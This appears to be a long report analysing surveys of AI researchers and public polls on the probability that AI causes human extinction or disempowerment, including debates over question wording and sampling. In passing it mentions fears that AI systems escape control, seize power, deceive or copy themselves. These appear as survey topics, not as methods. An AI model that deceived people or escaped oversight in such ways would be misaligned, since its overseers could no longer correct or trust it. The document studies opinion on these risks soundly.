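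Bauschard finds a deeper inconsistency between Amodei's writing on safety, where he fears that AI systems will escape control, and his writing on China, where he assumes they will obey the Chinese government. Amodei implies in the passage on China that either outcome would be bad. That is a fair reply about China, but a lead in AI protects the United States only if its own companies can control what they build.

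### Accepting the danger and rejecting a slowdown

Sam Altman accepted that AI was dangerous when he helped found OpenAI in 2015, and he reasoned about Google much as the race argument reasons about China. Vance came close to this position in a May 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump for the same reason, that whoever wins AI wins.

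Evidence that China would also stop could change the minds of people who hold this view. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that in December 2026 Amodei said he would support a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think-tank that generally wants faster innovation, proposes that the American government use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying limits on automated AI research. It also wants Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres in America, so that the country keeps its lead while it finds out whether an agreement is possible. People who think the danger is a hoax would believe that even a perfectly verifiable agreement would only delay the benefits.

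## What surveys show about AI researchers' beliefs

Open letters and resignations show that some AI researchers fear for humanity's survival. Surveys are a better guide to how common that fear is, because they also reach researchers who would never sign a letter. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists and asked some of them about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

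Since 2012, several groups have asked AI researchers to estimate, as a numerical probability, the risk that advanced AI poses to human survival. Among those who publish at the main AI conferences, the median estimate has stayed close to 5 per cent, but individual estimates range from 0 to 100 per cent.

### Two early surveys

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to answer a short questionnaire, and 170 did (31 per cent). They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". They told people to assume that it would exist at some point, and asked how good or bad its overall effect on humanity would be in the long run. Each person divided 100 per cent among five outcomes. The worst, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", got 18 per cent on average, but the four groups they had invited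 gave very different answers:

- 43 of 88 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave it 18 per cent.
- 72 of 111 participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI gave it 24 per cent.
- 26 of about 250 members of the Greek association for AI gave it 6 per cent.
- 29 of the 100 most cited living authors in AI gave it 8 per cent.

The overall figure is high mainly because two-thirds of the replies came from the conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The two more technical groups averaged about 7 per cent. The invitation also mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, which may have attracted some people and put off others. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts in AI, and that people who work on AGI might be predisposed to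 expect it soon.

Oren Etzioni had the same suspicion. In March 2016 he wrote to 193 fellows of the main American association of AI researchers, a title reserved for senior figures, and 80 replied (41 per cent). He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought people would achieve it. Nobody expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never. This was a better sample of the field's leaders, but Etzioni asked only about dates, which Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell criticised. Geoffrey Hinton, who was among the respondents, changed his mind seven years later about how soon superintelligence might come.

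### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, has repeated nearly the same survey several times. It invites researchers who have published at leading AI conferences, so the organisers do not have to judge who counts as an expert. The survey defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a more demanding definition than Müller and Bostrom's. Participants assume such machines will exist and divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

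Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* AI Impacts published the second on its website as the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the third in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| When people answered | Authors invited | Replies | Response rate | Median for "extremely bad" |
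|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| June–August 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| October 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

In a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues found a median of 2 per cent (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They changed the wording, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence, so the lower figure may not reflect a real difference in opinion.

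ChatGPT and GPT-4, which alarmed Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, came out between the second and third AI Impacts surveys and changed other researchers' forecasts too. In 2022 the combined forecast was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060. A year later that date had moved up to 2047. But the average probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share who put it at 10 per cent or more fell from 48 to 38 per cent. AI Impacts had widened its invitations from two conferences to five conferences and a journal, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had published at the original two held very similar views to the rest.

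The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from about half in 2016 to 69 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023. The median estimate of the danger did not rise over this period, and most of the increase in support came before ChatGPT was released.

In 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts also asked directly about extinction, giving each respondent one of three versions of the question at random. The first was how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second added a limit of 100 years, and the third was about the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The table compares the 2023 answers with those to the question about long-run outcomes.

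| What people estimated in October 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Depending on the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of people gave a probability of at least 10 per cent.

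The last row of the table should not be higher than the second, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. The same inconsistency appeared in 2022, when only about 150 people answered each version. AI Impacts suggested it might be chance, or that a specific story sounds more plausible than a general one. The larger 2023 samples make chance unlikely, since the means differ by 3.2 points with a standard error of about 1.2. Naming a cause apparently makes people give higher numbers, so there is reason to treat all these figures as rough.

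### How the median can be 5 and the mean 16.2

Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 78 per cent. The median is 5, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, which are both 5. The mean is the total, 162, divided by ten, or 16.2. The two most worried people contribute 118 of the 162 points. If the most worried person had said 8 instead of 78, the mean would fall to 9.2 and the median would still be 5.

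The real answers were similarly spread out. Kauk (2026) calculates in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 per cent of the 1,321 answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

The median better describes what a typical researcher believes. The mean is more useful to someone who must act without knowing which researcher to trust, because it is the probability they would reach by treating every respondent as equally likely to be right. Headlines in January 2024 mostly used the median, saying that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. This made it sound as if researchers agreed on this figure, and it left out disempowerment, which the question had included.

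In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Respondents disagreed about whether AI should slow down. When asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 per cent chose a slower pace, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. Only 5 per cent chose "much slower" in the survey, which was held seven months after the pause letter.

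### Probability and chief worry

A survey by a team at University College London (UCL) asked a different question, and its results seem to contradict these. In June and July 2024 the team invited 99,516 researchers with AI papers on a preprint website to take part, and analysed 4,260 replies. Respondents were asked to say in their own words, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 3,718 answers by topic. Only 3.4 per cent were about existential risk. The most common topics were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). The paper presents this as a corrective to the prominence of existential risk in the media and in policy.

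The two results are compatible because researchers can assign some probability to extinction and still worry more about something else. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction may well name misinformation as her main worry, because she is certain that AI is already spreading falsehoods and she sees them every day. If every researcher were like her, the median estimate of the probability of extinction would be 5 per cent, but nobody would name extinction as their main worry.

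The 2023 AI Impacts survey suggests that many researchers think this way. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of the participants how much concern eleven possible developments deserved. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The 5 per cent median estimate for extinction came from people in the same sample who answered other questions.

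The UCL figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent) separately, although some of those answers would fall under Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Adding both categories would bring the total to at most 8.4 per cent. Every topic also got a small share because respondents could name only one. Bias got 4.5 per cent, privacy 4.0 and inequality 3.8, but these figures don't show that AI researchers dismiss those problems.

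The UCL survey is good evidence that extinction does not readily come to mind for most AI researchers, which probably affects what they choose to work on and campaign about. The survey does not measure how likely they think extinction is. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment, with about 5 per cent doing so compared with 1 per cent of those who did not think it inevitable.

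### The dispute over the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts, and thought that almost any answer to those questions could be used to support alarming conclusions. He also doubted that most respondents had carefully analysed the risk before giving a number.

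Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, by then at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had not included the main conferences on AI ethics. Some researchers suspected that money from effective altruists had influenced the questions. O'Donovan and his colleagues at UCL argue that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and conceals how uncertain they are.

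Dietterich is right about the effect of assuming that such a machine will be built. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of that, and a 5 per cent chance of disaster if it happens, has an overall estimate of 2.5 per cent, so reporting 5 would double it. But of the questions about disaster, only the one about long-run outcomes contained this assumption. The direct questions about extinction did not, yet their medians were the same or higher and their means were much higher, which suggests that the assumption did not inflate the results much.

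Asking for a percentage may be a more serious problem. In one study, members of the public were told about very unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning (a 1-in-300,000 chance), and then estimated the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave a percentage.

Grace replied to the criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She argued that someone whose real estimate is one in a million would enter 0 or 1 per cent, not 5, and that many people had entered much higher numbers. As far as she knew, nobody had replicated the lightning result. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines, and so had more chance to reconsider, gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of the others. This is a convincing defence of the answers of 10 per cent and above, but less so of the 5s, since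 some people may use 5 per cent to mean "unlikely" without having a particular number in mind.

Grace also answered the criticism that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts offered $50 to encourage people who had no interest in it. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that the median estimate was also 5 per cent among those who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken part because they feared extinction.

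She criticised the UCL survey for a response rate of 4 per cent, against 15 per cent for her own AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan's team reports a rate of 7.6 per cent for the UCL survey. Both UCL figures are right, because the lower one counts only the 4,260 people in the final analysis, while the higher one counts all 7,595 who started the survey. AI Impacts counts everyone who answered any question, so it is fairer to compare its 15 per cent with about 7.6 per cent.

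Even a 15 per cent response rate is low enough that the people who didn't reply could change the result. If all of them would have said zero, the true median would be zero. That is very unlikely, but the median is reliable only if people who ignored the invitation think much like those who accepted it. Whatever the non-respondents think, about 1,020 people who had published at a leading AI venue, 37.8 per cent of those who answered, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, so the belief is not confined to a handful of philosophers and company heads.

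Grace acknowledged several limits. The answers vary so widely that most must be inaccurate. Some bias probably remains. Women, for example, responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. It is also unclear how much of the 5 per cent refers to literal extinction, since the direct questions included disempowerment and some participants mentioned other disasters in their comments.

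### Superforecasters and AI experts

Knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, read one another's arguments and revised their estimates. The organisers offered prizes for both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

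After months of debate, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. The debate had done little to narrow the gap. The remaining disagreement is hard to attribute to one side not having heard the other's case, though participants can read an argument without giving it much weight.

Each group had a weakness in judging this question. Superforecasters had earned their reputation by forecasting events months or a few years ahead, and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. Many of the AI experts had entered the field because they were already worried about the danger.

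The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its AI experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

The researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey made a similar mistake. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. OpenAI announced its solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, less than three years after the survey.

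These errors are a reason to discount the groups' dates, but they do not show whether the groups' estimates of extinction risk are too high or too low. Respondents in 2023 expected powerful AI 13 years sooner than those in 2022 did, but they did not give a higher probability of disaster, even though an earlier arrival would leave less time to make it safe.

### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon". In November 2026 Kauk was still using the 2023 answers as his benchmark for what AI researchers believe. The available surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly used different questions and respondents.

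The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, started in 2025, regularly surveys about 340 computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In early results, the typical expert expected AI to matter about as much by 2040 as electricity or the car had in the twentieth century. The experts gave roughly a one-in-three chance that it would matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. These forecasts cover the size of AI's effects but not whether they will be good or bad. The panel's main advantage is that many of its questions will soon have answers, so people can see which experts judged the pace of AI correctly.

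In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent, with a range of 5 to 95 per cent. The question did not specify AI as the cause, and at least one participant put extinction below 10 per cent and thought disempowerment much more likely.

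On balance, the respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI systems seizing power, but 43 of the 59 wanted more effort on the danger of people using AI to seize power. As in the UCL survey, a person's estimate of the total risk was a poor guide to what they wanted to work on next.

In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The study, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covered 24 kinds of risk over the following five years, and each expert rated the risks they knew about. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure, 21.5 per cent, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities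 such as deception, weapons design and copying themselves. It fell to about 12 per cent if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions.

The threshold for these numbers was much lower than extinction, so they are less alarming than they look beside a 5 per cent chance of extinction. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage of similar scale to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina, which cost more than $100 billion, would have met this definition. By contrast, Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in earlier tournaments gave estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030 for disasters that would kill some 800 million people. The difference is due partly to the definition and partly to who answered, but the figures do not show how much each contributed.

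The Delphi experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, but only 26.8 per cent picked them. The concentration of power came second, at 23.5 per cent.

In the newest survey, on 6 November 2026, Kauk gave the 2023 extinction question, word for word, to AI models and analysed the answers of 241 of them. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than among researchers. Kauk warns that the models are probably repeating what people have written, including the results of surveys like these. The models' agreement is therefore not independent evidence, and someone who asks a chatbot about the risk may get the impression of a consensus that human experts have never had.

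### How much selection explains

Different groups can give very different answers to the same question. Müller and Bostrom's four groups answered the same question within about six months, and their averages ranged from 6 to 24 per cent. The audience at Nate Soares's Harvard talk in March 2026 answered a version of the 2023 AI Impacts question before he spoke and averaged 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' 16.2. Kestin and Soares think the difference largely reflects who chose to attend. They also mention that the wording and answer format differed and that the surveys were more than two years apart.

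The median answer at the February meeting was 25 per cent, five times the median among AI researchers in 2023. Selection alone produced a fourfold difference between the groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed, so it could plausibly explain most of this gap, especially as people were invited to the meeting because they already worked on such risks. Nobody at the meeting answered below 5 per cent, while half of the AI researchers in 2023 answered 5 per cent or less.

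In the 2023 survey, estimates varied more with how much respondents had thought about the question than with where they worked. Respondents in universities and in industry gave the same median estimate, 5 per cent. Those who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those who had thought about it little. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those who had taken theirs in North America or Europe. People with first degrees from Asia were also less likely to respond, so a balanced sample might have produced a slightly higher overall median.

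The estimates in newspapers are an even more selective group, because reporters have little reason to write about a researcher who says 1 per cent. Besides Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent within a decade, Klainerman cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure is at the top of the range that contained the middle 90 per cent of researchers in 2023, while an estimate of 10 per cent is much less unusual.

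None of this shows which group is right. People who believe that AI could kill everyone are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, but people in those jobs may also learn things that give them good reason to worry. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations with a single survey. They would have to follow the same people for years, starting before those people chose what to work on, and see whether their estimates changed as they learned more. AI Impacts took a step toward this in 2022 by inviting participants from the 2016 and 2019 surveys to answer again.

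## What polls show about the public's beliefs

Pollsters usually ask people how concerned they are about AI, or whether they think a catastrophe is likely. They seldom ask for a probability, as AI Impacts did when it questioned researchers. In 2026 the share of Americans who gave an alarmed answer ranged from 27 to 73 per cent, depending on the question. Pollsters ask most questions only once, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that comparable data over many years are rare. Only questions repeated in the same words can show whether opinion has changed.

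### Questions repeated in the same words

Monmouth University asked Americans by telephone in spring 2015 and in January 2023 how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". The share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44 per cent of 1,005 people to 55 per cent of 805 (Monmouth University Poll, 2023). The margins of error were 3.1 and 5.7 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

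Opinions on other questions barely changed. The share who thought AI would do society more harm than good went from 42 per cent in 2015 to 41 per cent in 2023, and the share who expected thinking machines to hurt jobs and the economy went from 72 to 73 per cent. Fear for human survival therefore grew without people becoming more negative about AI in general. The second poll came about two months after the release of ChatGPT but before GPT-4, the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, so the famous warnings of 2023 cannot have caused the increase.

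The fear does not seem to have come from close attention to the subject. In both years, people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing. In the 2015 Monmouth University Poll, taken less than a year after Nick Bostrom's bestseller came out, only 28 per cent of college graduates were worried, compared with 54 per cent of people with no education beyond high school.

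The online pollster YouGov has asked Americans since April 2023 how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) started with an unusually large sample. The table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned in that poll and four later ones. The figure for late 2024 comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

| Date | People asked | Concerned |
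|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Concern in YouGov's polls fell by about ten percentage points between 2023 and late 2024, then returned to its 2023 level by spring 2026. YouGov (2025) also recorded 37 per cent in March 2025, so the low figure in late 2024 was not a one-off result. Comparing only 2024 with 2026 would show a surge rather than a recovery. The fall may reflect a period with less news about AI, but this is a guess.

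Monmouth and YouGov asked different questions, so their results do not form a single trend. The nine-point gap between Monmouth's 55 per cent in January 2023 and YouGov's 46 per cent in April is not good evidence that fear fell just as GPT-4 and the pause letter came out. Much of the gap arises because YouGov lets people choose "not sure", as 13 per cent did in April, while almost nobody volunteered that answer to Monmouth's interviewers. Among YouGov's respondents who gave an opinion, about 53 per cent were concerned, close to Monmouth's figure.

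The two pollsters' results differ much more on age. In January 2023 Monmouth found 61 per cent of people aged 55 and over worried, compared with 46 per cent of those under 35. In a second April 2023 poll, of 1,000 people, YouGov found the reverse, with 60 per cent of adults under 30 concerned and 30 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Monmouth telephoned a random sample, whereas YouGov's respondents had volunteered for an online panel. Careless answers may also have affected the YouGov result, since one in ten respondents said they were concerned about all nine possible causes of extinction listed, including an alien invasion. Claims that the young or the old fear AI more therefore need considerable caution.

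Pew Research Center has a longer series on a broader question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in summer 2023. It has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since then, including in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 people. A 2021 figure of 37 per cent came from a differently worded question. Somebody worried only about losing a job would count as concerned, so the series cannot measure fear of extinction. It does show that general unease about AI rose quickly in the first half of 2023 and then stopped rising.

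After six years of tracking, YouGov (2023) similarly reported a sudden ten-point increase in the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. YouGov connected the increase with ChatGPT and the Statement on AI Risk. In September 2026, after that month's warnings from inside the AI companies, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry had risen further.

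### What the wording adds

The headlines about majorities came from two polls in September 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. Two weeks earlier, the polling company Public First had asked about the risk in a poll for Politico, which was the source for Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The table also includes three other polls, including one for the magazine The Argument, described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The YouGov row shows the latest poll in its series (YouGov, 2026).

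| Poll | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | American adults | They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico and Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 American adults | There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Yahoo and YouGov, October 2025 | American adults | AI is likely to destroy humanity someday | 53% |
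| YouGov, March–April 2026 | 1,099 American adult citizens | They are concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

Quinnipiac's question is the easiest to agree with, because a threat may never materialise, "could" requires only a possibility, and a person can be concerned about something very unlikely if it would be bad enough. In August 2023, 75 per cent of Democratic voters and 78 per cent of Republican voters told YouGov they thought AI could someday threaten the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). Three months later, only 43 per cent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI *would* end the human race.

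Public First asked how large the risk of destruction was. Destruction is worse than a threat, and people can judge the size of a risk without feeling anything about it. The result depends heavily on which answers are counted. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought destruction "almost certain", 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. Without the moderate group, the total falls from 63 per cent to 37. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent similarly falls to 38 if only those who were *very* concerned are counted. YouGov's 45 per cent falls to 18.

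Polls that asked what was "likely", a more demanding word than "risk", found both 53 and 27 per cent. Opinion probably did not halve between October 2025 and June 2026, because YouGov's repeated question shows no such fall. One possible reason for the gap is that people can take "destroy humanity" to include the ruin of civilisation, while "extinct" means that everyone is dead. The word "someday" also raises the higher figure, because it sets no time limit. When an earlier American survey set deadlines, 9 per cent thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22 per cent within 50.

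Naming a cause can also raise the figures, as it did in the surveys of AI researchers. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, and 43 per cent of respondents were concerned. It then listed particular causes, and 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons.

The polls in the table were taken at different times, which accounts for some of the differences between them. Quinnipiac and Public First polled soon after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, when AI danger was in the news, so part of the gap between their figures and YouGov's from the spring may be a real increase. But the share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53 per cent, had changed little since March. An earlier Quinnipiac poll made people choose whether AI would threaten or help humanity, and 54 per cent chose "threaten",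 according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. The 19-point difference between that figure and the 73 per cent in 2026 can't be read as a rise in concern, because people who thought AI would mostly help could still say they were concerned in the 2026 poll.

It is also unclear which danger people have in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of the 73 per cent may therefore be thinking of terrorists or governments with powerful tools, rather than the autonomous AI that Bostrom and Stuart Russell mainly wrote about. But the question forced a choice, and people can fear both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

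In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of the Americans in the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warned of extinction meant it, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. These findings are compatible, because people can believe that company leaders are sincere without trusting them to do anything about the danger.

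### The split between liberals and conservatives

In 2023, 45 per cent of conservatives and 42 per cent of liberals worried about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but was 44 per cent among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Other polls that month also found a partisan split. In the Politico poll, 70 per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 per cent of Trump voters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. This gap is wider than Politico's, perhaps because "very serious" is a stricter standard and "the risks of AI" covers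 more than extinction.

The split between Democrats and Republicans began before President Trump's remarks that September. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov found that 51 per cent of Democrats and 41 per cent of Republicans expected AI's effects on society to be negative. In a slightly earlier YouGov poll, 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned that any technology would end the human race. Voters could still have been following politicians they liked and reacting against those they didn't, because the administration had been promoting AI since early 2025.

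Conservatives' concern hardly moved, though it should have fallen if Republicans were simply following Trump. He may have reassured them about as much as the news alarmed them, but he had not persuaded most of his voters by mid-September. He called the fear a hoax on 14 September, in the middle of the Politico poll, in which six in ten of his voters saw at least a moderate risk.

There are other possible explanations:

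- Liberals may have become gloomier about everything under a president they oppose. If so, their fear of nuclear war should have risen too, which YouGov could check by repeating its 2023 list of extinction threats.
- Liberals may have come to see AI as a project of billionaires they distrust. In that case, concern should have grown most among liberals with little trust in AI companies.
- Different people may now call themselves liberal. YouGov draws on a standing panel, so it could test this by comparing the answers of people it interviewed in both years.

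Two figures for each side, three years apart, are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities. Polls of liberals and conservatives taken between those dates would at least show whether the rise began with the new administration in January 2025, with the incidents of summer 2026, or at some other time.

Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. This may not conflict with YouGov's result, because the study combined sixteen worries, including discrimination and the suffering of AI systems, and a political difference over extinction could be hidden in the total.

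### Concern without priority

The Argument's poll gives the clearest evidence that people can believe in the danger without considering AI a top issue. In the poll, 27 per cent of voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25 per cent of all voters both thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

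About 2 per cent of voters, or some 60 of the 3,008 polled, both thought extinction likely and made AI a top issue. That is about 7 per cent of the voters who thought extinction likely (2 ÷ 27), compared with between 5 and 6 per cent of the rest (4 ÷ 73). These figures are rough because they come from rounded percentages, but they suggest that voters who expected extinction were hardly any more likely to treat AI as a priority. About two-thirds of the voters who made it a priority did not think extinction likely, and presumably had other reasons, such as jobs or data centres.

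Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. Jain compares this with abortion, where polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. By this account, AI could become a major issue very quickly, though Yank-Jacobs fears that it would take a crisis.

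Alternatively, many people who tell a pollster that extinction is "likely" may not hold the belief firmly. Saying so has no consequences for them, and they may never have considered the question before. In that case, a crisis would have to change what people believe as well as how much they care. The Argument polled voters before Coxon resigned, so they may rank AI higher now.

AI also ranks below older dangers when people compare threats to humanity. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, it came fifth of nine:

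| Possible cause of human extinction | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| A pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| An act of God | 42% |
| An asteroid | 37% |
| Inability to have children | 31% |
| An alien invasion | 25% |

More people say AI concerns them when a poll lists it as an option, because the list prompts people who would not have thought of it. In a British survey without such a list, researchers asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. Only about 9 per cent mentioned AI, roughly as many as mentioned natural disasters. Climate change came first with 58 per cent, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42 per cent and pandemics with 37 per cent.

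Even among the dangers of AI, extinction ranks far from the top for the public, as it does for AI researchers. In spring 2026 YouGov asked people how concerned they were about 15 other effects of AI, with each person answering about a random ten. The share who were *very* concerned ranged from 37 per cent for the reinforcement of social biases to 63 per cent for deepfakes, and was 45 per cent for the loss of jobs. Only 18 per cent were very concerned about extinction, which YouGov asked about separately in the same poll. These figures give little support to the fear that concern about extinction has displaced concern about present harms.

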